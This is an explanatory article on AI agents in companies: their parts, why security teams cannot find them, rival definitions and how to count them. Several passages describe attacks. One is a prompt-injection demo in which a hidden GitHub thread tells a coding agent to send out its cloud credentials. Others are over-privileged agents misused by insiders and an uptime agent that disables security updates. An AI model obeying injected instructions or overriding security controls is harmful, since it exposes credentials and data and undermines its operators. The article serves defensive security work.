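# What an AI agent is, and why security teams struggle to find the ones they have

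## The parts of an AI agent and what securing one requires

An AI agent is, roughly, a system in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out, though people in the field still dispute where the boundary lies. An agent can look up a customer's payment and issue a refund itself, instead of just telling the customer how to get one as a chatbot would. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, retrieve documents and run routine office tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 15% said their organisations had no agents in production, meaning in the live systems a business depends on, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*.

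Securing these agents usually falls to the team that already protects the company's laptops, servers and accounts. Often that team cannot say how many agents there are or where they run. Columbus (2026), *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, cites the security vendor CrowdStrike's account of a large customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* reports a survey with 418 responses, in which 82% of organisations had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about, while 68% claimed high visibility into their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half gave both answers. Both can be true, since a team has to be looking for unknown agents to find them. In Okta's *Global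 CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of some 300 security chiefs could say with confidence where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had permission to do.

These percentages deserve some suspicion. Okta sells login and access software, and the Cloud Security Alliance disclosed that Token Security, another vendor, paid for the survey of 418 and helped write its questions. "Agent or workflow" is also a loose category that might include an old script with a model call added. Still, the general finding is easy to believe given where the unknown agents turned up. IT Brief UK reported that 51% of respondents named internal automation or scripting environments, 47% named platforms for building on language models, 40% named hosted business software, and 40% named workflows that developers had made. Different people run each of these, and many can start an agent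 without asking anyone.

### The parts, and one trip round the loop

Official descriptions of an agent's parts mostly agree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), described an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Since the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have mostly written "SI agent", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI agent". NIST accordingly renamed its project on security controls for such systems *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October. The order gives "SI" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand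 causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), so the new name covers the same systems.

The model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send an email, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. For everything else, the agent depends on the harness (less commonly called scaffolding), the software around the model that sends it context, carries out the tool calls in its output and returns the results. Context is all the text the harness sends the model on a given call. It includes instructions, such as a developer's description of the agent's job and a user's request.

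Tools are the actions available to the agent, each with a name, a description and the details that a request must contain. Some come with the harness, and others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber agencies in five countries, including ASD's ACSC in Australia, warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

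Memory is information that the harness saves and puts back into the context later, sometimes in a different session (one continuous run of an agent). Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that other systems check before they let the agent do anything. The harness or the tool usually stores them, and the model never needs to see them.

For example, an online shop's support agent might receive a complaint that the shop charged a customer's card twice for one order. The harness sends the model the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform an action, in this case looking up the payments for that order. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool and runs the query with the agent's credentials. The query finds two charges, eleven seconds apart. The harness adds this result to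 the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model then outputs a tool call to file a ticket with the engineers, and the harness files it and returns the ticket number. On the third call, the model outputs a reply to the customer with no tool call, so the loop stops.

A long coding task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers the harness a natural place to monitor, log and block the agent's actions because they pass through it.

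The loop also creates a weakness, because the result of a tool call enters the same context as the instructions, and models do not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker who can write something the agent will read can therefore try to give it orders, which is known as prompt injection. Columbus described an attack that CrowdStrike staged at its conference in September 2026. A coding agent followed a link to a discussion thread on the code-hosting site GitHub containing hidden orders to load a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions) and send its cloud credentials to an outsider. CrowdStrike's own software blocked the attempt. This vendor demonstration shows how an attack can reach an agent, but not how often such attacks succeed.

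### Three agents in one company

The shop's support agent is one of three in an imaginary company.

Agent A is a coding agent on an engineer's laptop. Security teams call a device that people work on, such as a laptop, an endpoint. They usually install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on it, which records the device's processes, file access and network connections. Agent A runs inside a development container, which engineers use to keep one project's tools separate from everything else. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the machine.

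Agent B is the customer-support agent. The company's developers built it with an agent library, code they import into their own application to provide the loop of model calls and tool calls. The application is a service on the production cluster, the group of servers that runs the company's live systems. Software on the cluster starts, moves and stops the application's containers as demand changes, so B may run on one server in the morning and on four others by lunchtime.

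An employee in the finance department built agent C in an afternoon without writing code. The employee used a hosted business platform, which is software that a vendor runs on its own machines and customers use through a browser. Every Friday, C reads the week's support tickets and emails a summary of refunds to the employee's manager.

The agents differ in how they prove who they are. Agent B has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Agent C relies on access tokens, strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show what it may do. Anyone who holds a token can usually use it, which makes tokens worth stealing. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them from misuse.

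| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Writes and fixes code | Answers customers, files tickets | Summarises refunds |
| Harness runs on | An engineer's laptop, in a development container | The production cluster, inside a service | The platform vendor's servers |
| Acts with | The engineer's own login | A service account | Access tokens that the employee approved |
| Who set it up | The engineer, with a finished product | The company's developers | One employee in finance |

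When the complaint about the double charge comes in, B files a ticket and the engineer passes it to A. Agent A reads the payment code and finds that, after a slow response, the program tries the charge again without checking whether the first attempt went through. A writes a fix and runs the tests, and the engineer approves the change. On Friday, C counts the refund. B has no information about A, and the security team doesn't know C exists, but text has passed through all three agents. If B quotes the complaint in its ticket, text that a stranger typed into a support window enters the context of A, which edits the company's payment code.

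### What the security team has to know

To secure an agent, a team needs to know that it exists, who owns it, what it can reach and what it has done. Vendors and independent practitioners give similar lists. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) asks where a company's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the penetration-testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and map each one to its effective permissions, and that no tool can do much until that is done.

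A security team first has to know that an agent exists, because nobody can switch off an agent that they have not found. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly when something goes wrong. The paper is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but its preparatory steps are ordinary security practice. They begin with an asset inventory, a list of the devices, software and accounts that an organisation has to protect. Agents fit awkwardly into such a list. The company's inventory probably lists the engineer's laptop, the support service and the subscription to the business platform, and all three entries can be correct without mentioning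 an agent.

An agent's owner is the person who can explain what it is for and who has to act when it misbehaves. Ownership is hard to settle because several parties are involved in each agent. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among the model's developers, the agent's deployers, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside services the agent interacts with, and the users. For B, the deployer is a team with a manager and an on-call rota. For C, the deployer and the user are the same person in finance, who may not know that either role carries duties. If that person leaves, C may well keep sending its Friday email until somebody cancels the tokens. Companies have been slow to sort this out. Four in ten have yet to work out how their agents log in, according to the survey in Pogorelec (2026), *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*.

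An agent's tools and credentials together determine what it can reach. The usual rule, called least privilege, is to give a program only the access its task needs. The six-agency guidance from ASD's ACSC includes invented cases in which agents have more access than that. In one, a company gives a patching agent broad write access to its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. Another case closely resembles agent B. A support agent sorts tickets and looks up accounts, and its owners connect a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker who takes over the component gets into account management through the agent, then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

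Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, proposed at the CrowdStrike conference that an agent's scope should never exceed that of the person operating it. Agent A meets that standard but is still a concern, because it can do everything the engineer can do, and much of that is unrelated to double charges. The Frontier Model Forum relays a warning from practitioners about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can manipulate an agent with all three into handing over the data. Agent B has all three by design, since it reads customers' payment records, takes messages from anyone and writes replies to them. Removing any one of them would make it safer but much less useful as a support agent.

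Securing an agent also requires a record of what it has done. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. ASD's ACSC and its partners give several reasons why the record is hard to keep. Agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive. They can start sub-agents, other agents that do part of the task, without the operator noticing. Their tools may run outside the monitored part of the system. When an attacker misuses an agent's legitimate identity, the log entries look legitimate.

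Even without an attacker, the records of the double charge are hard to piece together. The ticket system shows that a service account opened a ticket. The code repository shows a change under the engineer's name, with no sign that a model wrote it unless A's harness added a note. The two entries are connected only by the ticket number, and only if somebody copied it into the description of the change.

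## Definitions of an AI agent, tested on borderline software

An agent, as defined so far, is a system in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out. That definition is enough to recognise the coding agent on the engineer's laptop, but it is less help with a script that calls a model once a night or a chatbot that only answers questions. *The Agent in the Room* (2026), a primer for business clients by the law firm Cahill, predicts that ten professionals would give ten different answers if asked what an agent is. It adds that companies and regulators rely on such assumptions when they decide how to supervise these systems and who is accountable for them.

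Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting definitions for different purposes. A textbook author wants one idea that fits every system in the book, and the compiler of a public index wants a list of manageable length. A security team wants to know what to look for and what to do with what it finds.

### The main definitions and what they are for

The broadest definition comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, as quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). Effectors are whatever a system acts with, such as a robot's wheels or a program's network connection. Because the definition says "can be viewed as", a pocket calculator qualifies if somebody chooses to treat the key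 presses as its senses and the display as its action. This breadth is useful to students, who can analyse a chess program and a robot with the same ideas. Another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts thermostats, dogs, companies and countries as agents, in a line quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's collection *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. A security team that adopted either definition would have to list nearly every program the company runs.

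Alan Chan and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on the harms of algorithmic systems, treated agency as a matter of degree. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) restates the paper's four properties. A system has more agency if it can reach a goal without precise instructions for getting there (underspecification) and if its actions affect the world with little or no human intervention (directness of impact). It also has more if it behaves as though it were pursuing an objective (goal-directedness) and if it can make a plan and follow it step by step (long-term planning).

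Agency comes in degrees, which makes compiling a list of agents awkward, because each system has to be either included or excluded. Casper and colleagues documented 67 systems available at the end of 2024. They excluded anything without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web. They also excluded bare models, most development frameworks, and narrow tools that only propose fixes to code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has more formal rules. A system must meet every agency criterion, every practicality criterion, and at least one impact criterion, such as having a developer that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

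These rules make sense for a public index but not for a company's inventory. Casper and colleagues note that many customer-service systems sold as "agentic" did not qualify, so the online shop's agent B might well have been excluded. Agent C, which one employee in finance built for a Friday email, has no public impact.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is intended not to depend on the viewer. Researchers who analyse AI safety often draw a diagram of causes and effects and assume which part is the agent, and a wrong assumption spoils the analysis.

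They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its earlier choice depended on the consequences, and it is an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not adjust to a wider pipe.

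The formal version pairs every variable in the diagram with a mechanism, a second variable that represents the rule for setting the first one's value. The experimenter changes one mechanism, such as the rule for where the cheese goes, and checks whether the mechanism behind the mouse's choice changes too. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

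Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep operating the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training stops, but the training process is.

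That seems to count against agents built on language models, whose internal parameters also stay fixed in use. Miehling and colleagues avoid this problem by turning the causal definition into "functional agency", which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and a language model partly meets the last because it adjusts to what is in its context. This reading seems right for agent A. If a command that used to run the tests starts returning errors, the errors enter the context and the model tries something else.

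The causal definition is still hard for a security team to use in practice, because someone has to change what the software's actions do and then watch how it responds. A laboratory can do this with one program, but a security team could hardly do it with the 18,000 agents that CrowdStrike reported finding at a single customer.

Government bodies have mostly described agents by their parts. NIST's notice of January 2026 describes a generative model and scaffolding software, with tools that let the model take "a range of discretionary actions". NIST does not specify how much choice makes an action discretionary. Because it was asking for comments on security, it also limited the subject to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots and retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to a model, unless they have been set up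 to act autonomously. This limit sets the scope of a consultation and is not a general definition of agents, but it is the most useful part of these texts for a security team because it directs attention to what the software can alter.

In guidance published in May 2026, the six cyber agencies (ASD's ACSC and its partners) describe agents as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. They contrast agentic systems with older uses of language models in terms very close to Chan's four properties, but with "acting autonomously" in place of directness of impact. Their list of "key attributes" includes measurable goals, permissions, access to tools, and metrics by which the designer judges how well the agent works. Writing all of these down would help anyone building an agent, but as a test of whether something is an agent, the list would wrongly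 exclude agent C, because its creator never thought about metrics.

People who build agents tend to use a shorter definition. *Building effective agents*, first published by the AI developer Anthropic in 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order in which models and tools run, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. The distinction is clear, although Anthropic has probably caused some confusion by calling both "agentic systems". It adds that agents are typically just language models using tools in a loop, with each result informing the next step. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on nearly the same definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies that the loop ends. Willison considered adding that a user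 must set the goal, but decided against it because one agent can set the goal for another.

### Whether the word is still useful

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two papers from one AI conference that both had agents in the title. In one, the agents were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they were programs learning by trial and error to play hide-and-seek. A benchmark for "agents" could reasonably test either kind without providing any information about the other. Bent worries more that the confusion spreads to policymakers, who may copy a definition without knowing which field it came from. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) notes that researchers had been defining and building agents for decades before technology blogs took up the term "agentic AI".

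Bent proposes a minimum standard with three requirements. The system must make lasting changes to its environment that someone else could observe, pursue goals through several steps while adjusting to circumstances, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that pass are then graded on five scales, including autonomy and learning. A simple chatbot fails the standard, while a robot vacuum cleaner passes with a low grade for learning. A language model with tools might pass or fail depending on how its developers connected the tools, and Bent accepts that one system could pass while another of similar design fails.

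A month later, Willison reached the opposite conclusion. He had avoided the word "agent" for years, and had once collected 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025, he found he could use the word with other engineers without explaining it, but he didn't claim the same for everyone else. Business people often used it to mean a replacement for an employee, and OpenAI used it for systems that work independently, for a product that operated a web browser, and for a programming library.

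Bent's and Willison's views are compatible because they apply to different audiences. Engineers who build on language models understand each other when they use the word "agent". But a security team has to ask about agents across a whole company, and the developers of agent B and the employee who made agent C may understand the question differently.

In November 2025, Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed a definition based on six properties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turned these into a checklist. A system that has a goal, perceives and acts has "minimal agency". It is an "agentic system" if it also works in repeated cycles, changes its behaviour in response to feedback and has a defined stopping point.

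In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) instead distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary process, which executes a program. His definition has four parts, written (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*): a goal, a policy generator, a memory that lasts across interactions, and an interface to an environment. The most important part is the policy generator, which works out a course of action while the system is running, without a complete model of the task prepared beforehand.

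Foster uses this to exclude some highly independent software. A Kubernetes operator, for instance, keeps a cluster of servers in the condition its administrators have specified. It runs for months and acts without human approval, but a developer fixed its responses in advance. Older planning programs did produce new plans as they ran, but Foster responds that engineers first had to give them a formal description of every action and its effects. He also admits that the boundary is gradual, running from a fixed procedure through adjustable rules and planners to open-ended generation.

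Foster is useful for security because it explains why agents are hard to check. A team can inspect a fixed policy before the software goes live, but an agent's course of action does not exist yet, so the team can only test the system that will generate it.

### Seven borderline cases

The table applies six of these definitions to seven pieces of software. Most entries extend a definition's wording to a case its authors did not discuss, so another reader could dispute a few of them. The causal column uses the version of the definition by Miehling and colleagues.

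| Software | Perceives and acts | Four properties | Causal | NIST's scope | Six agencies | Tools in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Weakly | No | No | No | No |
| Document-answering chatbot | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | No | No | No |
| Nightly script with one model call | Yes | Weakly | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Fixed workflow with model steps | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
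| Coding assistant that asks before each action | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Unattended coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MCP server | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The causal definition comes from theorists and the loop definition from programmers, but their columns nearly match. This is because a model with fixed parameters can respond to the effects of its actions only if the harness sends it the results, which the loop does.

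A **thermostat** is an agent by the textbook definitions but not by the others. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on, which is enough to count as perceiving and acting. It also has two of Chan's properties in a small way, since it acts directly and behaves as if it had the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. But it can't work out for itself how to warm the room, and it doesn't plan. A thermostat on the company network may well be a risk, but the usual rules for connected devices cover it, so security teams don't need to decide whether it is an agent.

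People disagree about whether a **document-answering chatbot** acts when it answers a question. Suppose the software runs one search for each question and gives the model the passages it finds. The six agencies would exclude it because they distinguish systems that generate content for people to use from systems that act. Bent would also exclude it because it makes no lasting change. Liu and colleagues would include it. Their checklist removes the action property for question-answering assistants, on the grounds that these do not act on their environment, so an assistant with a goal and perception still reaches minimal agency. This is a strange choice for a framework about risk, because security teams have more reason to care about action than about the other properties.

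A chatbot can do harm without being an agent. Liu and colleagues put a document assistant in their highest risk tier if it remembers users across sessions and handles regulated data. A small change can also make the assistant count as an agent. If the model is allowed to write its own web searches and decide when to stop searching, it is using tools in a loop, and each search sends words it chose outside the company. NIST's phrase about persistent changes does not clearly cover these searches, because a confidential sentence in a query can leave the company without changing anything in its systems.

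The **nightly script** sends each new support ticket to a model, gets back a one-word label such as "billing", and saves it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, excludes both single model calls and fixed scripts, because neither revises its behaviour as circumstances change. The agencies' wording doesn't clearly include or exclude the script, which runs without human intervention and relies on a model to interpret the tickets but has no long-term plan.

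Bent quotes a different test from LangChain, a company that makes an agent library. LangChain calls a system an agent if a language model decides the "control flow of an application", meaning which part of the program runs next. The labelling script fails this test because it saves the label whatever the word is. If a developer adds a line that closes any ticket labelled "spam", the model's one-word output determines whether a customer gets a reply. The script then passes LangChain's test but still fails Anthropic's.

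The **fixed workflow** is the hardest case and probably the most important for a security team. Suppose the shop replaces agent B with a three-step program. A model extracts the order number from the customer's message, a second model call answers "refund" or "refuse", and ordinary code pays the refund if the answer is "refund". Anthropic would call this a workflow because the code fixes the path. Under NIST's wording, the classification depends on whether a choice between two branches is "discretionary", though the refund is certainly a persistent change.

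A message that persuades the model to answer "refund" gets an attacker money whether the software is called a workflow or an agent. The potential damage is more limited with the workflow, which can pay one refund per message, up to whatever limit the code sets. An agent with tools for refunds, account changes and email could combine them in ways its developers never considered. The workflow therefore calls for as much suspicion as an agent about what it reads, but less about what it might do.

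Agent C may be one of these. Under Anthropic's definition, C is a workflow if the platform always fetches the week's tickets, has a model summarize them and sends the summary to the same manager. It is an agent if the model has a search tool and an email tool and chooses the recipient itself. The employee who built C in a browser may not know which it is, and the platform may sell both as "agents".

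The disagreement over the **coding assistant that asks before each action** is about human approval. Because a person must approve every change, the assistant has less of what Chan calls directness of impact. The six agencies say that agentic systems are meant to work without continuous human intervention, which on a strict reading excludes this assistant. Needing approval doesn't rule it out for Anthropic, which expects agents to pause for feedback at checkpoints. Poole and Mackworth's *Agents Situated in Environments* uses the term "semi-autonomous agent" for one that acts with a human in the loop.

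Defining an agent as software that acts without human approval would be a mistake for security. An engineer can often turn off approval requests, or accept forty in a row without reading them, and the software would then become an agent even though only a setting or the engineer's behavior had changed. Liu and colleagues handle this better by recording autonomy separately, on a borrowed five-level scale that runs from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch.

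The **unattended coding agent** fits all six definitions, though Bent and Foster might hesitate, because both require memory that lasts between interactions and some coding agents start each session with none. Willison counts the running record of a single task as enough memory. His view is more useful here, at least for security, because an agent that runs for four minutes and forgets everything can still delete a database.

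The **MCP server** is an agent only under the textbook definition, since it receives requests and acts on them. Under the other definitions it is a tool that agents use, because it waits for requests and has no goal of its own. However, a developer can put a model with its own loop behind the server. The calling agent is then using a second agent as if it were a tool, and this may not be visible in the request or the reply.

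### Does a security team need a definition?

The argument that a team must define agents before it can secure them has four premises.

1. Agents need some controls that other software does not.
2. A team can apply those controls only to systems that it has identified as agents.
3. To identify them consistently, the people doing the work need a shared rule.
4. They do not have a shared rule already.

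If all four are true, agreeing on a rule has to come first. The definitions above show that there is no shared rule. It is also hard to deny that a team must identify systems before treating them specially, and that two people with different rules will produce different lists.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that agents need controls of their own. NIST's notice supports this claim by separating ordinary software flaws, which agents share, from risks that come with the model. The model risks include hostile text in what the model reads, hidden behaviour planted in the model, and a model that nobody has tampered with but that pursues the wrong objective. As an example of the last, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause restarts. A conventional search for intruders would find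 none, because no attacker is involved.

A sceptical engineer could reject the whole argument and say that the security team should spend its time on permissions instead of definitions. On this view, software does damage through the credentials it holds and the processes it runs, and security teams already know how to restrict both. If B's service account cannot issue a refund above £100, that limit holds whether B is an agent, a workflow or a badly written script.

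Official guidance supports this. The six agencies tell organisations to deal with AI inside their existing security frameworks, because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". The checklist by Liu and colleagues also gives it some support. It classifies a system's agency, but that classification does not affect the final risk tier. In their worked examples, a decision-support tool that only gives people information reaches the top tier because it handles sensitive data, despite a low average score.

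Foster gives the strongest reply. Access control checks who is making a request and whether that account may perform the operation, but not what the operation is for. The same service account makes the same permitted request whether B refunds the customer who paid twice or a stranger who hid an instruction in a message. Foster argues that no existing mechanism represents authority that depends on the goal an agent is supposed to serve. He adds that the mechanisms that keep programs apart do not detect prompt injection, because it involves no break-in of the usual kind. The agencies also concede part of this, noting that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

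The objection also has a problem with Agent A, which runs on the engineer's laptop and uses the engineer's own login. To restrict A without restricting the engineer, the security team has to give A a separate account. It will do that only after deciding that A is the type of software that should have one, which requires a way to tell the types apart.

The sceptic is right, however, that security work shouldn't wait for a definition. Nobody should leave an account with excessive permissions while a committee debates what an agent is, and a limit on refunds helps from the day somebody sets it. Nor does a definition supply the goal-dependent authority that Foster finds missing. With a definition, though, the team knows where to add further checks and can compare a count of agents in January with one in June. The word "before" in the original argument is therefore too strong, since a team can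 start securing its agents without a definition, though it needs one to measure its progress.

### What a security definition needs

A definition for this purpose must be checkable from outside the software. Goals and long-term plans are poor criteria because an investigator cannot see them and a vendor can claim them for almost anything. An investigator can more easily establish that a program calls a model, what tools and credentials it has, and what changed after it ran. Even the loop is difficult to confirm from outside, because a workflow with three model calls can look identical to an agent that happens to make three. Telling them apart requires the code or the vendor's documentation.

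The definition should also depend on what the system can change, as NIST's scope does, but it must also cover sending data out. Otherwise, an agent that leaks a customer list through web searches would be exempt. The definition should be based on what the system is able to do, since an agent that has never deleted anything may still have permission to delete everything.

One definition that meets both conditions is that **an AI agent is a system in which a generative model's output determines the software's next action, and at least one possible action changes something outside the system or sends data out of it.** The word "generative" excludes ordinary spam filters, which also choose between actions. A spammer can get a message past such a filter but cannot use the message to give it a different task.

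The definition still has to state what happens to the borderline cases, so that two people do not decide them differently:

- The thermostat is out, because it contains no generative model.
- The document-answering chatbot is out while the software runs a fixed search, and in once the model can choose actions that send data elsewhere.
- The nightly script is out if it only saves a label, and in if the label decides what happens to the ticket.
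- The fixed workflow is in when a model's answer selects a branch that pays, deletes or sends something. Its entry should note that the code limits its possible actions.
- Both coding systems are in. Whether a person approves each action belongs in the entry as a detail that may change.
- The MCP server is out unless a model inside it chooses actions. The team should still record it as a tool of every agent that can call it, along with any credentials it holds.

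This definition is wider than Anthropic's, and it will put some minor automations on the list. That seems acceptable, because a team can rank those low once it knows what they can change, whereas a narrow definition would leave the refund workflow off the list.

The security team will still be unable to see inside some systems, including agent C. It is safer to treat such a system as an agent until its owner or vendor shows that the model does not influence what happens next. The finance employee probably cannot show this without help from the platform's vendor, so C stays on the list for now.

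## What counts as one agent

Two people can agree that agent A, the coding agent on the engineer's laptop, belongs on the company's list but disagree about how many entries it needs. One might list the product once because the company bought it once. The other might list it once for every project folder where the engineer has set it up, because it can query the payments database in one folder and only edit documentation in another. Both lists would be accurate, but anyone who compared the totals would think the second person had found far more agents.

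### Six possible units

The broadest unit is the product, a named piece of software such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It counts once no matter how many people use it. An installation is one copy of a product on one machine, so Claude Code on ten laptops counts as ten installations.

A configuration is a particular set of instructions, tools and credentials. One installed copy can have many, and adding another takes little effort. Sullivan, in *How do you discover agents that aren't in the inventory?*, explains that connecting an agent to an MCP server can take a few lines in a settings file. A scan of the laptop's software would find the agent but not those lines. (Sullivan works for Speakeasy, which sells software for managing agents, but anyone with a coding agent can check this point.)

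An identity is the account or token that an agent presents to other systems. Agent B has one service account, so it counts as one agent by this unit, even when it runs on four servers. Agent A has no identity of its own because it uses the engineer's login, so a count of agents' identities would miss it. Such omissions may be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which the vendor Aembit commissioned, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

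The two smallest units are the session and the sub-agent. If B starts a new session for each customer who writes in, counting by session gives hundreds of agents on a busy day at the shop. Sub-agents add more, and some finish their part of the task and disappear within minutes. Counts of either unit need a time period. A company can report that it has 20 installations, but it has to report its sessions as 60 a day, or 1,200 in a month of 20 working days.

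### What security products count

Microsoft has published an unusually clear rule for what counts as one agent. A preview feature in Microsoft Defender, its endpoint security software, lists the agents on Windows devices and treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows one entry. If that person also runs it on a second machine, it would count as two under this rule.

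Even this rule is somewhat ambiguous, because Microsoft does not explain what makes two agents the same type. Its list of supported agents includes Claude Code in two forms, a command-line program and a code editor extension, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in three. An engineer who uses every form of both products might have two entries or five.

The rule also puts 15 folders with different permissions under one entry. Defender partly makes up for this by listing the MCP servers that certain agents are set up to use. Still, a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether an entry stands for one harmless setup or for 15, one of which could reach customers' payment records.

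CrowdStrike (2026) says the inventory in its Falcon Guardian product covers "every running and dormant agent" on Windows and macOS, and shows who deployed each one and its security status. The word "dormant" suggests that CrowdStrike counts something that persists when nothing is running, probably an installation or a configuration. The announcement gives no rule for deciding when two findings are the same agent. In a demonstration that Columbus describes, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service without anyone enrolling it. If the product does this for every installation, its counts by installation and by identity will be equal.

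Speakeasy counts findings, and each one becomes an inventory record that names the agent's account and the person responsible for it, and shows what the agent can reach and whether anyone has approved it. Speakeasy's software logs sessions separately and uses them to update the date it last saw the agent. This is sensible, but the total depends on how well the software recognises when it has found the same agent by different routes.

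Government guidance leans towards counting agents by identity. The six cyber agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, according to TechInformed. The agencies also say that some agents create sub-agents, so a developer who follows the guidance has to decide whether a sub-agent that runs for two minutes needs keys too.

### Ten engineers, counted six ways

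Suppose ten engineers at the online shop each use two coding agents on one laptop. Each engineer has set up each agent in 15 project folders. Each agent runs three sessions a day, and each session starts five sub-agents.

| Unit | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 2 |
| Login that the agents use | 10 engineers | 10 |
| User, device and agent type | 10 × 1 × 2 | 20 |
| Project configuration | 20 × 15 | 300 |
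| Session | 20 × 3 | 60 a day |
| Running agent, including sub-agents | 60 + (60 × 5) | 360 a day |

The largest number is 180 times the smallest, and all six describe the same ten people on the same day.

For licensing, the shop needs to count the users of each product. Vendors' administration pages usually list seats, meaning the people entitled to use the product, and here there are 20. Microsoft's rule also gives 20, but only because each engineer has one laptop. If the shop gave every engineer a second laptop with the same software, Defender's count would rise to 40 while the number of seats stayed at 20.

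An access review is a regular check on whether each account still needs its permissions. The reviewer can start with the ten logins, because an agent that uses an engineer's login can potentially reach whatever the engineer can. But the reviewer also has to look at the 300 configurations, because a configuration can add access of its own. Sullivan gives the example of a code editor whose settings connect it to the company's code repositories with a separate token. If 280 of the configurations are copies of a standard setup, the reviewer can check the standard once and then read the 20 exceptions.

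Incident response needs the smallest units. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that when an agent misbehaves, responders have to establish what set it off, which systems it reached and who owns it. To answer the first two questions, they have to find the right session among that day's 60, and possibly the right one of its five sub-agents. They can use an entry saying that the engineer has Claude Code on a laptop to find the owner, but not to learn what happened at 14:20.

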